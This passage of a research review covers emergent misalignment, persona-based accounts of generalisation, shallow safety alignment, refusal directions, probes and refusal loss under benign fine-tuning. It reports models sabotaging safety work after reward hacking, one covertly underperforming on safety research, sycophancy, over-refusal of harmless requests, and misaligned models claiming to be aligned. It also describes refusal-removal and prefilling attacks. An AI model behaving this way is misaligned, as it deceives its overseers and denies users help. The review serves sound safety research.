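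They also fine-tuned the trait-trained model and another model on bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the two fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. RL on good traits may have confined the damage to medicine, but the other model had not been through this RL stage, and any RL run of that size might have made the model harder to change. The researchers acknowledge this. They could settle the question by fine-tuning the baseline that had the standard RL on the same bad advice.

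### The same breadth in the bad direction

OpenAI ran the health-only experiment because narrow training can also make a model worse in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later researchers produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. RL can produce it too. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that at about the point in training when models learned to exploit flaws in their reward, they also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work.

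A leading explanation is the persona account, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out in 2026 as the persona selection model. To predict text by many kinds of people, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character. Later training selects one of them as the assistant and refines it. The selected character then acts in every domain, including those that the training data never touched. In simplified form:

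$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples}\mid\text{character})\,P(\text{character})$$

As an invented example, suppose the assistant starts with a 1% chance of being malicious. A malicious assistant would put a security hole in half of its programs, and a well-meaning one in 5%. Each insecure program multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so three of them raise the probability from 1% to 91%. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but the example shows how a few narrow cases could have broad effects. By the same reasoning, rewarding the assistant for withdrawing an unsupported medical claim favours an honest character, who would also not fake a coding test.

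Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found direct support for this inside models. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features, to four open models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to the assistant's identity. Turning up a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single features in a misaligned model made its behavior almost normal again. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories of villains and domination.

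Good conduct can also spread from one narrow subject. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had no safety training. They used 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers about one kind of harm, either harassment or illegal activity. The model became safer across a general benchmark, including on kinds of harm the researchers had filtered out of the data.

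A greater tendency to refuse could explain that result, but another finding fits the persona account better. The safe answers came in four versions, each revised to follow a different constitution, such as a consequentialist or a Kantian one. A model trained on the consequentialist answers about one kind of harm agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with Kantian ones. However, agreeing with a statement is a weak test of character, and each version of the answers may have contained some of its theory's vocabulary.

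### What would count against the persona account

If training selects a single character, the model should behave badly wherever that character has an opportunity, however far the subject is from the training data. The character should also be recognisably the same across tasks, and different sets of bad examples should change the model internally in similar ways. Researchers have found exceptions to all three predictions.

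Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the harmful effects of fine-tuning weaken on questions further from the training data. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in twelve combinations, and asked each one 822 questions that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. They defined a question's distance as the difference between how the model represented it and the average training prompt before fine-tuning. Answers to more distant questions tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For models that were instead told to be evil, the average correlation on a similar set of questions was −0.08. If fine-tuning had selected an evil character outright, the two correlations should have been similar.

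The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. It was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the relationship was strongest. The average for prompted models also combines very different values, from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. In three of the four datasets, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to misbehave.

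Li, Dai and colleagues then rewrote training examples in a new format while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also removed an internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing a direction found in that same model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. The two datasets evidently did not produce the same character in the same way.

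In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether misalignment is consistent across tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six bad datasets, then asked each resulting model whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet the model trained on bad security advice gave a harmful answer to 97% of the test questions at least once in ten tries.

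This is weaker evidence against a character than it appears, because a deceitful character would also claim to be aligned. Both groups could therefore be consistent in their own way. But it means a developer can't check for this kind of damage by asking the model about itself.

Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment evaluations, the average correlation between two evaluations in OpenAI's own scores was 0.107, a rough measure of how much different kinds of good conduct have in common. That was higher than chance would produce, but it should have been much higher if one underlying character determined most of the results.

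A weaker version of the persona account is still consistent with this evidence. Training may strengthen tendencies that many situations share, but have less effect in situations that the model represents as very different. Li, Dai and colleagues tested only SFT, so it is unknown whether the effect of RL fades in the same way. OpenAI could test this by checking whether its health-only model gained less on evaluations that are more distant from the health conversations.

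### Forty-nine trained values, 66 measured

All these experiments trained models on several behaviours at once. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (October 2026) instead trained models on one value at a time. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and found enough suitable data to train on 49. They trained a separate copy of each of four base models on each value, once by DPO with 4,000 pairs of answers and once by SFT, but did not use RL.

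To measure the effects, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions and the model has to choose. If a model follows value 2 in a share $a$ of the relevant scenarios before training on value 1, and in a share $a'$ afterwards, the generalization score is

$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a}\ \text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

If a model chooses fairness in 60% of the scenarios that involve it before training on truthfulness, and in 70% afterward, the score is 0.10 divided by 0.40, or 0.25. The training closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. A score of −1 would mean that the model no longer chose fairness in any of these scenarios. Scoring every combination gives a table of 49 rows and 66 columns for each model and training method.

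Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these tables without doing the training. One method compared the written descriptions of two values with a standard measure of text similarity. It barely predicted the real effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Other methods compared the model's internal activations. For each value, the researchers collected answers that supported it and answers that opposed it, and averaged the difference in activations between them. Two values with similar differences should affect each other more. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45.

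Any method that treats the effect of truthfulness on fairness as equal to the reverse effect could reach a correlation of at most 0.89, because the real effects are not symmetrical. A correlation of 0.45 is therefore useful for deciding which side effects to test first, but too low to replace the tests. A developer who guesses from a constitution's wording which values support each other would do little better than chance.

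The same measurements also helped somewhat in choosing which values to combine. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then tested the models on conversations containing an earlier assistant reply that violated those values. Models were more likely to return to good behaviour when the values they were trained on had similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not significantly correlated with recovery.

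The study can't show whether training on one value makes a model better in general, because each scenario sets two values against each other, so one can usually gain only if another loses. In OpenAI's evaluations, a model could improve on all of them at once, which may partly explain why OpenAI's results look so much more encouraging.

### Good values with bad side effects

A good value can bring unwanted behaviour with it. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu and colleagues, trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models made substantially more errors and became more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give problematic advice. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models on a variety of beneficial values and found that they became more sycophantic. On the persona account, these models may have learned to imitate people who comfort others by agreeing with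 them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

Sycophancy may be especially hard to contain. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* reports that models fine-tuned to flatter users in one domain did so about equally often in others. Unsafe advice spread less, and the researchers reduced its spread further by updating only the model's last three layers. After training on bad medical advice, for example, a model updated in its last three layers gave less unsafe advice about home repairs than one updated in its first three, even when both were equally unsafe on medical questions. The choice of layers made almost no difference to the spread of sycophancy. The researchers did not train any good traits,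 so a developer who updates only the last layers to avoid side effects might also lose the spread that made OpenAI's health conversations useful.

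## Whether the behaviour survives later training, and what shows inside the model

The tests described so far examine a model right after safety training. Customers often fine-tune it again on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless, so a developer can check whether the good behaviour lasts. Researchers can also look for signals inside the model and test whether they track harm or only familiar wording. Both checks seem to tell us more about what a model has learned than a score on a set of requests does, but both are easy to misread.

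### Safety a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base versions and found that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. They call this shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

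The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answers were forced to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had evidently learned from pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

The probability of a harmful response $h$ to a request $x$ is a product of two factors:

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

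Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. The second then stays high, so the model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already filled in, Llama 2 Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would affect only the opening of a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest of it fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it less. Their theorem assumes that $p$ gets close to 1, but in their measurements it levelled off at around 0.5.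 At that value, later tokens would still get about half the maximum push, so the effect probably explains only part of why training is limited to the opening.

Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on answers to 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the answer began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. This training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 42% to 3% when the response was made to start with five harmful tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the training schedule, and its method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learned to assess the conversation before answering, and the changes from training were spread across the assessment.

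Depth in this sense is separate from generalization to new requests. A model with a keyword shortcut could suppress harmful text throughout its response, but only when the request contained the keyword.

### One refusal direction or several

Researchers have also looked for refusal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

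*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several directions that affect refusal independently, which casts doubt on the earlier evidence that safety training adds a simple switch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. The directions for different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for more context.

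Removing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of refusals intact in the categories unrelated to safety, so one direction doesn't account for every kind of refusal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that finding refusal in one part of a model does not show that the model's safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

The most important revision comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a direction separate from the refusal direction represents whether a request is harmful. Adding this harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the request as harmful. The researchers also found cases where a model internally represented a request as harmless but still refused it.

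### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. For an activation vector $h$, it computes a score

$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

and labels the request harmful if the score is above a threshold. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples without changing the model. If such a score can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the two are linearly separable.

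Probes for harm often score almost perfectly, but they can do so by detecting wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models and got over 98% accuracy on new requests from the training datasets. On two harmful datasets not used in training, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the requests. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on new requests from the training datasets.

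The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

A probe learns from a finite set of examples, so it faces the same ambiguity as a safety-trained model. If all the harmful examples are instructions and many harmless ones are questions, the probe may learn to separate them by phrasing, an easier feature, rather than by harm. It could then fail on new data even if the model does represent harm.

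Activations can also separate prompts in ways unrelated to refusal. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) distinguished three forms of prompt using activations from a model's first layer, but the signal that predicted refusal became strong only from about layer 31.

### Refusals after 138 harmless fine-tunes

When fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, the model may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still represent the distinction but refuse less. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used probes to test which had happened. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84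 of these versions.

Most of the damage came from general instruction data. Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 of its runs on the seven main models. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. For example, Llama 3.1 8B still refused to explain how to rob a bank after training on 1,600 mathematics problems, but began to plan the robbery after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples.

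The researchers fitted a probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They used it at two points: the last token of the request, and the last token before the answer, where standard template text hands over to the assistant. They measured the separation between the two kinds of request as

$$d'=\frac{\text{mean score, harmful}-\text{mean score, harmless}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

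The table shows the median share of the original separation that remained after fine-tuning.

| Probe or test data | End of request, refusal kept | End of request, refusal weakened | Before answer, refusal kept | Before answer, refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Probe fitted again to each model | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Original probe, XSTest pairs | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
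| Original probe, requests from other sources | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Control: probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the end of the request, the original probe separated harmful from harmless requests in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, the harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the ones the model then answered had moved furthest. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained at this point (rank correlation −0.87).

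The control for request length shows that fine-tuning generally disturbs the activations before the answer, so some of the loss is unrelated to harm. But the loss for harm followed the change in refusals much more closely than the loss for length did. Cao, Lyu and colleagues make no causal claim, and the shift before the answer could accompany the weaker refusals without causing them.

The near-perfect separation also came partly from the datasets, because the harmful and harmless requests had different sources. On requests from new sources, the probe at the end of the request caught only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones in the original models and wrongly flagged 1% to 6% of harmless lookalikes. The probe before the answer caught 97% to 99% of the harmful requests but also flagged 47% to 83% of the lookalikes. This probe therefore seems to track the model's tendency to refuse more than the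 harmfulness of the request.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The experiment gives good evidence that a model can stop refusing while its activations still distinguish the requests it used to refuse. That distinction doesn't require safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained probes on base Llama 3 8B and two safety-trained versions. All three probes were about 99.7% accurate, even though a safety classifier rated 92.5% of the base model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe.

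These probes may also have relied partly on differences between datasets. Even a perfect probe would show only that information about harm is present in the model. A disposition to refuse requires the model to use that information when it chooses its answer. To find out whether it does, a developer has to test the model's behaviour or change the internal signal and observe the effect, as Zhao and colleagues did.

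Information about harmfulness can remain available inside a model while it writes a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of responses. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart at those tokens as the responses grew longer. *HARC* (2026) tries to make models use this information by fine-tuning them to link their harmfulness and refusal directions.

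### Fixed refusals and prompt-specific answers

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also tested whether the content of the training answers affects how long safety lasts. They trained Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe answer written for each request. They also included harmless requests with ordinary answers in the training data.

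The model learned the fixed refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast. Within about 100 training steps, it reproduced either one almost word for word, including on harmful requests it hadn't seen. A fixed refusal therefore doesn't depend on the request, apart from whatever marks it as harmful, which could be an alarming word or a sound general concept of harm. The model's word overlap with the prompt-specific answers never got as high, but no model could be expected to match a varied answer to a new request word for word.

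A comparison of gradients, the changes that training would make to the model's final layer, supports the same conclusion. For four harmful prompts, the gradient's size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, 26.2 for a fixed explanation and 7.3 for prompt-specific answers. The model already assigned fairly high probability to the prompt-specific answers, so training on them would change it less. These answers were also longer than the refusals, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of length.

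To test whether the behaviour survived later training, the researchers trained three base models on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless requests, then on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. For the prompt-specific answers, a chat model analysed why each request was harmful before responding. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Prompt-specific answers, before | Prompt-specific answers, after |
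|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Models trained on prompt-specific answers were safer both before and after the Alpaca training, but they too became much less safe. In Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points, slightly more than the 26-point rise after training on stock refusals. Only Llama clearly retained more of its safety, rather than just starting out safer. The effect of DPO safety training also faded. Mistral's rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to 71% with the new method and to 75% without it.

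Teaching models to recover from a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues had done, didn't solve the problem either. When Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues added examples of such recoveries to the prompt-specific data, all three models ended up less safe after the Alpaca training, at 69% to 79%.

On XSTest, the Llama models refused 9.2% of harmless questions after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on prompt-specific answers. The behaviour learned from prompt-specific answers lasted longer, but the models were no better at distinguishing harmful questions from harmless lookalikes. Kim and Kim had found much less over-refusal when the training answers contained reasons without a refusal phrase.

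### Uniform refusals in public data

Stock refusals are common in real training sets. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured how varied the answers were in three public safety datasets. In about 100,000 answers from WildJailbreak, distinct pairs of adjacent words made up 4.8% of all pairs, compared with 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. The other two were more varied, at 10.3% and 15.2%.

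Liu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with increasing shares of safety data. The model refused 63% of harmless XSTest questions when trained with no safety data, 84% when safety data made up 40% of the mix, and 97% with safety data alone. As the share of safety data rose, the main patterns of variation in the model's residual stream (the running activations that pass from layer to layer) moved further from those of the model trained without safety data.

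This is weak evidence that uniform wording causes over-refusal. The refusal rate rose with the share of safety data, and the 63% rate without any safety data must have another cause. In the WildTeaming experiment, training on the same WildJailbreak data caused almost no over-refusal once the mix included enough contrast cases.

The explanation of what happens inside the model is also doubtful. Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute over-refusal to variation becoming concentrated in a few directions. They describe their remedy as a penalty on this concentration, but the formula they give rewards it. The remedy did reduce over-refusal, so if the formula is right, the remedy worked for some other reason.

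### Whether fragile means shallow

If a behaviour disappears after a little harmless training, we can conclude that it was just a surface pattern only if general dispositions usually survive such training. Suppose that a surface pattern and a general disposition are equally likely at first, and that a given fine-tune would remove the pattern 80% of the time and the disposition 60% of the time. If the behaviour disappears, the probability that it was a surface pattern rises only from 50% to 57%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

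Two results suggest that dispositions can be fragile. In the sea-trading experiment, documents gave a model a preference for the fairness charter that it applied in new cases, but 164 contrary demonstrations overrode it. OpenAI's trait-trained model had improved across dozens of evaluations, but it gave much worse medical answers after training on bad medical advice. Both cases involved data that opposed the behaviour, so they don't show how often harmless data would have the same effect.

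Shallow behaviour can also persist through later training. Safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of responses from Llama 2 Chat and Gemma 7B, and both models relied on stock openings. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on three harmless tasks. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's went from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on database queries raised Llama's rate to 15.4% and Gemma's to 2.8%. After training on mathematics problems, both rates stayed below 4%.

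Limiting how much fine-tuning changes the opening of a model's responses can preserve safety without changing what the model has learned about harm. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on dialogue summaries and restricted changes to its predictions for the first five tokens of each response, the attack success rate reached only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good as with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who allows customers to fine-tune a model could use this method, but the lower attack success rate would not be evidence that the model has a deeper disposition to avoid harm.

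Retention also depends on the later training. The same Llama model kept its refusals after training on mathematics problems but lost many of them after training on Alpaca, so one result isn't enough to tell what its safety training had taught it. Even with the same model and data, compliance rates differed across the three random seeds Cao, Lyu and colleagues used, by a median of 5 percentage points and by as many as 26. A developer who compares two safety datasets by retention therefore needs several runs for each, the same later training, and models that start out equally safe.

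To find out whether retention reveals anything about generalization, researchers would need models whose lessons they already know. They could train one model on data where an alarming word always predicts refusal, and another on data with enough harmless uses of such words to rule out that shortcut. They would then test both on paraphrases, harmless lookalikes and new kinds of harm to confirm that the first had learned the keyword and the second something more general. Next, they could fine-tune both on the same harmless data, using several seeds. If both models lost their refusals on familiar harmful requests at the same rate, retention would not indicate which lesson a model had learned.
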